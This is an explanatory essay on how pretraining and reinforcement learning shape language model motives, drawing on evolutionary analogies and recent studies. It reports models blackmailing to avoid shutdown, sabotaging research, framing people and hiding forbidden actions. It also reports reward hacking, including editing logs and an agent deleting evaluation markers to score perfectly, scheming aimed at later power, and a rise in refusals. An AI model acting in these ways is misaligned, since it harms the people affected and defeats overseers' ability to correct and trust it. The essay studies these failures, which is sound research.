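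The essay gives an example from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Even though this task is purely token prediction, Claude tracked its position in the line and compared that with the expected length, rather than relying only on which tokens usually come before a break. It did this using spiral-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space.

If a chatbot's goal were accurate prediction, it could make its text very easy to predict by repeating a single word, because each token it produces becomes part of the text it continues. Carefully explaining a tax form would be a strange way to pursue that goal. Some models might still have it, but the pretraining objective alone isn't enough evidence that they do.

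"Next-word predictor" is still a fair description of how a language model produces text. The forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* explains that a program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, then runs the model again. The content of the pretraining text can also affect a model's aims. For example, Turner suggests that models may act out stereotypes about AI.

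### Do intended values carry over?

Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to be harmless, but in tests with fictional scenarios they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in the safety training. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave the model tools and a job to do by itself. The researchers think the model took the unfamiliar prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

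They first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on thousands of scenarios much like the tests, with an assistant that resisted the temptation. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, with good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
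| Near copies, with better reasoning about ethics | About 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% or less |

Training on near copies of the tests improved the test results but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. The advice data did reduce it, even though it was much less like the tests. In that data, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the test rate was 19%.

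A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training instead. Someone who knew only that Sonnet 4.5 had been trained not to blackmail people and had passed the test would have expected it to behave better than it did.

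Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the training didn't fully align the model's own views with the character Anthropic intended. The model still answered somewhat differently when asked what it thinks than when asked what Claude thinks. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

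In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model directly for good character traits. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations that called for them. The conversations covered 12 fields, including law, health and engineering, and made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

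The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. Of the statistically significant differences, 30 were improvements and 3 were declines. In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including one that checked whether it cheated on impossible coding tasks. Its score there rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large gain, though a score of 0.40 still allows for a lot of cheating.

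Another comparison shows how much the result depends on what the graders reward. The researchers trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. So training a model to be helpful can do little for its honesty, even when the training conversations raise questions of honesty.

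Part of the improvement may come from caution. The trait-trained model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and refused more often in the evaluations too. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where both models gave a real answer. A model that had learned what graders approve of might also score well on many of these tests. The trait-trained model did improve on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user data, which makes it less likely that it behaved well only on artificial-looking tests.

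AI systems can now develop some of these remedies themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train away ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models, in longer audits and on a benchmark that Claude hadn't used to develop them.

Anthropic's wider experience has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The more hopeful experiments are consistent with this, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets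 of training data and drew attention to the ones that worked best. Their first attempt showed the poor generalization Lindsey describes.

### How much the developers' intentions tell us

Inferring a model's goal from its developers' purpose is something like taking the design stance, but here there really are designers. They choose the data and graders to produce certain aims, then test the result and try again. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

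The intended goal is also a plausible explanation of good results in training. Many substitute goals would earn a high reward, but as Kokotajlo points out, the intended goal usually would too, so one needs a reason to expect a substitute. In CoinRun, the agent seems to have learned to go right because that was easier than learning to find a coin among the pixels. A language model already has a concept of honesty from pretraining, so honesty may be easier for it to learn than the coin was for the CoinRun agent. However, a model can understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal.

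A model may learn some of the values its developers intended but not others. Kokotajlo gives the example of a model that developers train to be both helpful and harmless. Never threatening users doesn't make it less helpful, so that rule should be easy to learn. But refusing to take part in an unethical scheme may lower its helpfulness score, so training may weaken that rule.

Developers' intentions are therefore a better guide to a model's behavior in some situations than in others. If developers trained a model to be honest in chats, that is a good reason to expect honest answers to ordinary questions, but a weaker reason to trust its report on a night of unsupervised programming, especially if other training rewarded it for appearing to have finished.

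## Is a model selected for a goal?

Some writers say that training selects some behaviours over others, rather than talking about what trainers rewarded or intended. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer argues for this language by comparing training to breeding dogs that sit on command, rather than to rewarding them with biscuits for sitting. Ringer also imagines training from the model's side, pretending that it is conscious. It wakes up with no memories, takes some actions and loses consciousness, then wakes up again with no memories and slightly different tendencies, without ever receiving a reward.

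Talking this way changes what one expects of a model. Ringer had assumed that models pursue goals by default, but came to see this as something that training might or might not produce. The common worry about deception then becomes two worries. The first is that people might approve a report because they haven't noticed it's false, and training would then make such reports more likely even if the model had no goal. The second is that training might produce a model that pursues some internal aim closely tied to approval, and that this model might deceive people on purpose. Only the second worry requires training to make the model pursue an aim.

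However, the language of selection can mislead people too. They may reason that because training selected for honesty, honesty must be the model's goal. It also isn't obvious what training selects from, since ordinary training repeatedly changes the parameters of a single model, whereas a breeder chooses among many dogs.

### A population of answers

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat the model's possible outputs as the population. Each prompt-answer pair is a member, and its probability is its share of the population. A training step makes some answers more probable and others less, much as hungry birds make brown beetles more common over a generation.

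A trait is anything about an answer that one can score, such as its length or how much it flatters the user. The derivation uses these quantities:

- s is the trait score of a particular answer to a particular prompt.
- T is the trait level, the average of s over all the answers, with each answer counted according to its probability.
- ω (omega) is an answer's weight, its probability after the training step divided by its probability before.
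- E[ ] means an average over the population as it was before the step.

Since each new probability is the old one times ω, the average of anything over the new population equals the average of ω times that thing over the old one. If s′ is the trait score after the step, the new trait level is E[ω · s′], and the change is

ΔT = E[ω · s′] − E[s]

Writing s′ as s + Δs turns this into E[ω · s] − E[s] + E[ω · Δs]. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average weight E[ω] is 1. The first two terms are therefore E[ω · s] − E[ω] · E[s], which is the definition of the covariance of ω and s:

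ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track how natural selection shifts a trait's average between generations. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when answers with more of the trait became more probable. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the members themselves. It is zero for traits of the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

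Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers to a question. Five are correct, and four of those sound confident. Of the five wrong answers, one sounds confident. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.5 and that of each wrong answer by 0.5.

| Kind of answer | Number | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 4 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
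| Correct and hesitant | 1 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 4 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The chance of a confident answer rises from 0.50 to 0.65, although nobody rewarded confidence. The Price equation gives the same increase, since the covariance is E[ω · s] − E[s] = 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. If the four confident answers in one group had been the wrong ones, the chance of a confident answer would have fallen to 0.35.

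If training continued until only correct answers were left, 80% of answers would sound confident, because that is the share among the correct ones. The share would go no higher, since the weights depend only on correctness. In a real network, though, all answers depend on the same parameters, so an update might also make the model sound confident on questions it gets wrong. Those answers would then get the weights of wrong answers.

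### Traits that come along with the reward

Soubki and colleagues call this process trait hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads or declines during training even though the reward function doesn't explicitly target it. They compare it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

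They first simulated a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning reward, and some actions had a trait that didn't affect the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality actions and declined when it was more common among low-quality ones. If no action had the trait to begin with, training couldn't produce it.

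They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical prompt contained a hint that another person had suggested option D, followed by the problem (36 + 22) × 6 and four options. The model earned reward only for choosing the correct option, whether or not it matched the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and another set of runs had no hints.

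To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues gave the model 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints. They checked how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint pointed to it. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint made almost no difference to models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. Estimates from the Price equation, based on sampled answers, were within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

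The floppy ears presumably didn't help make the foxes tame, but following hints did help the model earn reward. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward. For a very small model, copying may also have been easier to learn than multiplying. The example therefore clearly shows a correct reward producing a habit nobody wanted, but it doesn't show training producing a trait that merely accompanies success.

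In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits inside a model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as they trained it on word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and followed 15 of them: five that were most active in answers that earned reward, five that were most active in answers that didn't, and five unrelated to reward. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less, mostly within the first five updates, while the unrelated features stayed near their starting levels. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

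For this test, the researchers froze the network's early layers, where they measured the features, so a given text always produced the same activity there. Normal training changes those layers too, so the internal pattern that represents a concept may shift. A monitor used during training to detect a dangerous trait could then miss it by looking for the old pattern.

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so no experiment could refute it, which makes the close match between estimate and measurement less surprising. The experiments show that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate those terms well. Computing the weights requires the updated model, so the equation can be used to explain a past change but not to predict the next one.

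### Forecasting which behaviours will spread

The AI company Reflection tried to forecast such changes while training Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows another equation from biology, the replicator equation, which describes how quickly one type displaces others in a population. If p is the share of answers that show some behaviour, the log-odds of p change at a rate of roughly

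2 · c · g · p(1 − p)

Here c is a constant for the speed of learning, which Reflection fitted to a single completed run, and g is the behaviour's selective advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. If g is positive the behaviour spreads, if it's negative the behaviour declines, and if it's near zero the behaviour stays about as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning. A few dozen groups of scored answers are enough to estimate both p and g before reinforcement learning starts.

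Rare behaviours become more common slowly at first because of the factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the simplified calculation about reward-seeking. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by researchers at Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in reinforcement learning.

Reflection ran into this limit when training Beam to admit ignorance. The model rarely declined to answer factual questions, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Reflection therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in which about two thirds of the answers were abstentions. It then began reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess is more likely than not to be right.

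Reflection also applied the same reasoning to the reward itself, which should rise faster when the answers to a prompt differ more in score. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains for the various parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best score the model could reach in several attempts.

The 318 runs tested only predictions about reward, but Reflection also reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a given misbehaviour would spread or decline under different reward functions. Reflection used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and templated answers.

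Other side effects became apparent only after training. Some of Beam's tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing details, and it then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added graders that penalized padding and unjustified requests for clarification, and Beam asked needless questions less often.

Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework Apollo Research published in December 2026, is a more general attempt to measure the pressures that make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, argue that numbers would give people common ground in a debate that has relied mostly on qualitative arguments. They tested the framework on several reinforcement learning setups.

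### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a distinction that helps locate the mistake in "training selected for honesty, so honesty is the model's goal". His example is a toy tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of shelves whose holes get smaller toward the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, since they get through, but selection *for* small size, since size is why they get through. A small ball painted red would still reach the bottom, and a large green one would still get stuck.

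In the example of the ten answers, there was selection of confident answers and selection for correct ones. The Price equation can't distinguish the two, because confidence and correctness both have a positive covariance with the score. To tell them apart, someone would have to change one trait and leave everything else alone, for instance by rewriting the confident answers in a hesitant tone and grading them again. A program that checks only the final number would give the rewritten answers the same scores. Human raters might prefer the confident versions, and then their ratings would also select for confidence.

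Soubki and colleagues illustrate the difference with the long-tailed widowbird, an African bird whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. They argue that long tails correlate with reproductive success but don't cause it. However, in the experiment they cite, males with extra feathers glued to their tails mated more successfully, which suggests selection for long tails, at least through female choice. The foxes' ears are a better example, because Belyaev chose the foxes only for tameness.

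Even if training selects for a behaviour, that doesn't establish that the model has a matching goal. Suppose graders can check every statement, and honest answers earn more reward because they are honest. Training then selects for honest answers. The model might produce them because it aims to be honest, because it wants the graders' approval, or because it has a habit of repeating what it finds in its sources. The Price equation relates the scores of answers to changes in their probability, and it has no term for what the model represents.

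It can also be unclear which behaviour training selected for. In the original CoinRun training, for example, reaching the coin and moving right both helped the model get the reward.

### Different motives that score equally well

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motives we should expect training to favour. They consider "cognitive patterns" rather than a population of answers. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences what the model does, such as whatever makes Turner's robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. A pattern gains influence when training strengthens it because of the behaviour it leads to.

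Some of these patterns are motivations, which favour actions that the model expects to lead to some result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word loosely enough that a model could have a motivation to close every bracket it opens. They don't claim that anything inside the model looks like a motive or a belief, so a "motivation" in their sense need not be a goal that the model represents.

They draw a diagram of causes and effects for a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The model's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns still have influence when people use the finished model, and that influence has further effects. In principle, three kinds of motive could do as well as possible in this set-up.

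| Motive | How it does well in training | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or influence over the released model's behaviour | It aims directly at being selected, or at something that closely causes it | Probably continue to do what training would favour |
| Scheming | It has a long-term aim and behaves well so that it will have influence later | Try to gain power, which is useful for almost any long-term aim |
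| A mixture of narrow motives | It wants tests to pass, wants to please the reward model, and so on | Anything from behaving as before to something dangerous, depending on the mixture |

Selection alone doesn't determine which of these motives a model ends up with, because all of them could lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. They could still lead to very different behaviour once the model has opportunities it didn't have in training. Motives also vary within each group. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking isn't an especially likely motive among models that aim at something close to being selected.

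The motive developers intended may do slightly worse than all three. If a programming task contains a faulty test that demands the wrong output, a model that wants to follow the user's instructions will fail the test, while a model that wants every test to pass, or wants the reward, will find a way to pass it. Unless developers repair the test or change the instructions to ask for the rewarded behaviour, training pushes against the motive they intended.

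Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the model can do. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can edit the log but not the reward that training uses, it may edit the log instead of doing its task, and then training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the log either, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward that training uses.

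A model that relies on a separate narrow motive for each kind of task has none that fits a new kind. If it can work out what would score well on the new task, training will strengthen the more general motive behind that reasoning. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each could be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris point to a model trained by Anthropic researchers that was motivated to game its reward in coding tasks but behaved well in conversations.

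### Tendencies the model starts with

A model doesn't necessarily end up with the motive that does best under selection. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, where the result depends on the prior probabilities as well as the evidence. If one motive starts out 100 times as likely as another, and selection favours the second by a factor of three, the first is still about 33 times as likely. Training is also too short to find the best possible behaviour. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some cheats that would have earned more reward, so training never strengthens them.

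Several considerations affect which motives are likely at the start, and they favour different answers:

- **Pretraining:** The text a model has learned from makes some motives more familiar, including the intended ones if developers describe them clearly.
- **Simplicity:** One general motive, such as seeking reward, may need fewer parameters than a long list of narrow ones.
- **Number:** A great many long-term aims would lead a model to scheme, which might make scheming more likely than seeking reward.
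- **Speed:** A narrow habit needs less reasoning than a plan to get reward, and a schemer also has to work out why reward would help it.
- **Disuse:** A schemer that only ever needs to earn reward in training may gradually lose its original aim and come to value reward itself.

Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, so the model gives no probabilities for the three motives. The argument from number also works only if training could produce each possible aim about equally easily, which there is little reason to assume. The model is more useful for finding gaps in an argument. Someone who predicts scheming because schemers would do well in training also has to explain why the other motives, which would do equally well, are less likely.

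Developers also select among models after reinforcement learning. They test a model, decide whether to release it and often change the training if they dislike the result. One test is to credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward should accept, even though this shows developers what it wants. A model that wants influence after release should refuse, and so should a careful schemer. Testing can therefore remove simple reward-seekers and favour the motives developers want, but it may also favour models that are good at hiding their motives. However, schemers have to tell a test from a real opportunity, and a mistake could expose them.

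### What the behavioral selection model leaves out

Mallen and Shlegeris's model takes little account of the order in which things happen. Suppose developers catch an AI using a certain cheat early in training and penalize it a few times. The AI may then never try a subtler version that would have escaped notice and earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if training usually works like this, their model won't help much in predicting motives. A comment on *Physics of RL* identifies another gap: training may favour some motives because they improve their rewards faster than others, even if they start out less effective.

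A later clarification mainly emphasizes a different omission, the effect of a model's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motives. It also compares AI systems with people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as natural selection. Copies of a model that share a memory could pass ideas to one another, and some ideas would spread more easily than others. If systems gain better memory and more control over their own learning, their motives may keep changing after release, so selection during training would explain less of what they do.

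A more basic difficulty is that the boundaries between computations in a network are much harder to identify than those of an answer, which is a definite piece of text with a probability. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, describes starting with a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete to survive gradient descent. Defining a circuit seemed like a detail to settle later, but it became the main problem because the predictions depended heavily on what counted as a circuit and what counted as its environment.

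Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, is more hopeful that terms that better match how training works could help researchers understand and predict models, and judges the terms by whether they do. Reflection's forecasts are a modest success by that standard, but they concern behaviours that a grader can recognize in a finished answer. For motives, researchers would first need a way to tell which pattern produced an answer when several could have produced it.

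## How closely do mistakes about training match mistakes about evolution?

Many mistakes about training resemble mistakes about evolution, but the two processes differ, so a claim that is false of evolution may be partly true of training. The table lists each pair of mistakes and how closely they match.

| Error about evolution | Counterpart about training | What they share | Where they differ | Match |
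|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals pass on traits they acquired through use or effort | A model learns permanently from use | Activity alone causes lasting change | Training does make lasting changes to a model | Partial |
| A trait appeared because the animals needed it | A model develops whatever it needs to succeed | A need takes the place of a mechanism | Developers can notice the need and supply examples | Close for reinforcement learning |
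| Someone or something designed the trait for a purpose | A model has a trait because its developers intended it | A purpose explains the trait | Models really do have designers | Loose |
| A whole species changes together | A model changes uniformly | Variation goes unnoticed | One model does change as a whole | Loose |
| All members of a species share a fixed nature | A true self lies beneath the training | A hidden nature explains what we see | Later training overwrites the original parameters | Loose |
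| Animals want what their traits evolved to achieve | A model wants what its training rewarded | The history of a behaviour stands in for its motive | A model can know about rewards and aim at them | Closest |

### Is gradient descent Lamarckian?

The Lamarckian mistake about a blacksmith is to think that his children inherit his strong arms. Training does make lasting changes to a model's parameters, and on average they improve its score. The mistake about a model is to think that use or effort causes those changes.

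Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) describes how the members of one generation of animals together go through many billions of steps of learning, and lose what they learned when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly shift how common each trait is. In training, each update starts from the parameters that the previous one left, so the model keeps what it has learned unless later updates overwrite it.

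Computer scientists who evolve neural networks call a method Lamarckian if offspring inherit what their parents learned, and Darwinian if they don't. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), networks adjust their own weights while attempting a task. The Lamarckian version writes the adjusted weights into the "genes" that the next generation inherits, while the Darwinian version discards them. (The two versions performed about equally well, so inheriting what the parents learned doesn't always help much.) By this definition, ordinary training is Lamarckian if each update counts as a lifetime and the updated model as the offspring.

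Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares gradient descent to evolution, and a model's use of the text in front of it to human learning. On that comparison, a conversation corresponds to a lifetime. Without a saved note, the next conversation starts from scratch, just as the blacksmith's son starts with ordinary arms. The belief that a chatbot learns permanently from every conversation therefore matches the Lamarckian mistake fairly closely, whereas the belief that training makes lasting improvements isn't a mistake. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) warns that outside biology it may be unclear what is replicating, which is the difficulty in comparing training to evolution.

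Gradients also have a direction, whereas a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how much direction can matter. Individuals choose between two actions, and the population grows fastest when the share choosing an action equals that action's chance of success. When one action's chance of success rises from 40% to 60%, one individual in 10,000 already chooses it 60% of the time, and the rest choose it 40% of the time.

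In the Darwinian version, everyone keeps their inherited behaviour, and the population adapts only as the descendants of the rare individuals take over. In the Lamarckian version, the others also close a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and pass the improvement on:

new behaviour = old behaviour + 0.1 × (0.6 − old behaviour)

In the Lamarckian version, behaviour goes from 40% to 42%, then to 43.8%. After 22 generations, the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 2. The population's lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it has fallen to about 1% of its original level. The Darwinian version takes about 145 generations to get that far. If nobody has the better behaviour at the start, the Lamarckian population still adapts, but the Darwinian one never does because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation.

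Lo and Zhao liken their learning rule to AI training. The comparison fits supervised learning better than reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning, like the Darwinian version, has to start from something that already occurs.

Directed gradients and undirected mutations also differ less than they seem to. A program can train a network by changing its parameters at random, then keeping or rejecting each change according to its effect on the loss. The changes are undirected, but the ones the program keeps tend to reduce the loss. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved that when the changes are very small, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and that the average over many runs is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. Steady improvement therefore doesn't prove that the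 individual changes were directed toward it.

Even a gradient doesn't point towards what the model needs. If graders prefer flattery, the update makes the model more flattering, even if its users need criticism. Use alone doesn't change a model either. Swinging a hammer affects a blacksmith's arms, but a released model can answer a million questions without its parameters changing.

### Does a model develop what it needs?

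People who say that a model "kept failing, so it found a way" leave out the same step as students who say that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that separate a model's need for a behaviour from its chances of trying it.

Researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only the hammer opens the chest. A failed attempt with the key looks the same either way. After one failure, an ideal player would estimate a 21% chance that the lock has changed, and after two failures, 57%. If only one attempt is left at that point, the player should switch to the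 hammer, which has a 57% chance of working, compared with about 34% for the key.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. They varied how often the original games had shown a player switching to the hammer early enough. The locks and the reward were the same in every version, so the model needed the hammer equally in each.

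When the original games showed the switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs learned it, provided that the model made only 4 or 16 attempts at each puzzle. When the games showed it in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even reduced the model's small initial probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and reinforcement learning kept strengthening its use.

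The models in these experiments learn from groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and a model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the untrained model's probabilities to calculate the expected number of such groups in each run. That number predicted fairly well in which of 400 runs the model would learn to switch.

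| Expected number of successful groups | Share of runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| About 10 | 1 in 10 |
| About 35 | Half |
| About 80 | 9 in 10 |

Effort, measured as the number of attempts, explains the results no better than need does. Each run included 102,400 attempts, but models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16 attempts and in only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. The models found the hammer about as often in both cases, but larger groups meant fewer groups, and a second success in the same group adds little.

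More training did help when it brought more successful groups. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the earlier 90 had learned, close to the 15.1 that the calculation had predicted. The model succeeded because rare successes eventually occurred and training strengthened them, much as a larger population has more chances of a useful mutation. "It kept trying until it found a way" may describe what happened quite well, but it leaves out this cause.

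A model can also learn to do something in a situation where it has never tried it. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of changing tools after the usual one fails, which had succeeded on other obstacles.

The figure of 35 groups is specific to this puzzle world, where the largest model had 85 million parameters. In another 910 runs, the researchers changed the model size, the learning rate and other settings. Some changes raised or lowered the number of successful groups a run needed, but counting successful groups still predicted success better than counting attempts or puzzles.

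A model's needs can affect its training when developers recognize and meet them, whereas nobody does this for giraffes as they evolve. For example, Reflection saw that Beam needed examples of admitting ignorance and supplied them before reinforcement learning began.

### When a model's choices affect its training

Behaviour can influence evolution even though animals don't inherit what they learn. A longer neck is of little use to an animal that eats only grass, so a habit of reaching for leaves can affect which mutations spread. Biologists call the effect of individual learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

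In reinforcement learning the influence is more direct, because the model produces the answers that it trains on. A model might prefer to give blunt feedback and know that its graders would reward flattery. If it never flatters anyone, there are no flattering answers for training to reinforce. The model's effort hasn't changed its parameters, but its choices have limited how training can change them. Doing this on purpose would take a lot of foresight, and developers could get around it by fine-tuning the model on flattering examples.

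A system might also decide how widely to search for improvements, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution. In their model, the system generates variants of its behaviour in each generation, an outside evaluator picks the best, and learning continues from there. The lost growth falls to 1% of its original level in about 6 generations with one variant per generation and about 4 with ten, compared with 22 for learning alone.

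The system's choice affects how fast it changes, but the evaluator sets the direction. If the evaluator has the wrong target, producing more variants only gets the system to the wrong behaviour sooner. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use.

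### Designers and variation

It is wrong to explain a beetle's traits by a designer's purpose, but often right to explain an AI model's traits that way. *Darwin's tales*, a study of children's books about evolution, points out that people can properly explain a human-made object by its function. A chair has a seat because someone wanted to sit down, and a chatbot may be polite because its developers wanted it to be.

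Kampourakis recommends asking how a trait came to exist, whether or not the explanation mentions a purpose, and this works for models too. If developers rewarded polite answers because they wanted politeness, their purpose is part of how the model became polite. But if a model writes long answers only because graders happened to prefer them, it is wrong to say "it is wordy so that users get all the details", because nobody had that purpose.

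*Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* contrasts a man who exercises to get bigger muscles with a virus that supposedly mutated to become more contagious. Only the man acts for a purpose. People give both kinds of explanation for AI. "They added harder tests to improve its code" states the developers' actual purpose. "It learned to cheat in order to pass the tests" wrongly attributes a purpose to the model, as the statement about the virus does, unless the model was already aiming to pass the tests when it cheated.

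The belief that a whole species changes together is another mistake about animals that is largely true of models. The beetle population turned brown without any beetle changing colour, but training does change an individual model, and every copy of the new version has the same parameters. People can still overlook variation in the model's behaviour. In the puzzle experiments, for example, reinforcement learning raised the probability of choosing the hammer after two failures from 56% to 77%, so the model still chose the key in nearly a quarter of cases.

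Training runs also vary. Across 210 runs in which the switch was more or less rare, the model learned it for none of the nine kinds of obstacle in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in 19. Someone who concludes from a single run that reinforcement learning does or doesn't teach switching ignores this variation, much as students ignore variation among beetles.

The belief that a chatbot has a true self beneath its training is a looser match for essentialism about species. Students who hold the essentialist view use a species' nature to explain why its members are alike, while people who believe in a chatbot's true self use it to explain why the chatbot sometimes behaves out of character.

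### Function and motive

The closest match is between the mistake of thinking that people eat cake because, deep down, they want to reproduce and the mistake of thinking that a model writes correct code because it wants reward. In both cases, someone assumes that the reason a behaviour spread is also the individual's motive, although many other motives would have led to the same behaviour. The studies of students mostly cover how traits arise, so they don't show how often people make this mistake about animals.

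The inference that something aims at what it was selected for is equally weak in both cases, but its conclusion is more likely to be true of a model. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out that our genes contain no concept of genetic fitness and that people took thousands of years to develop one. An animal can't aim at something it has no concept of. A language model can define genetic fitness on request, and it can know about graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it could aim at a grader's approval, as the copy of o3 from late in training seemed to do.

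### The argument from human evolution

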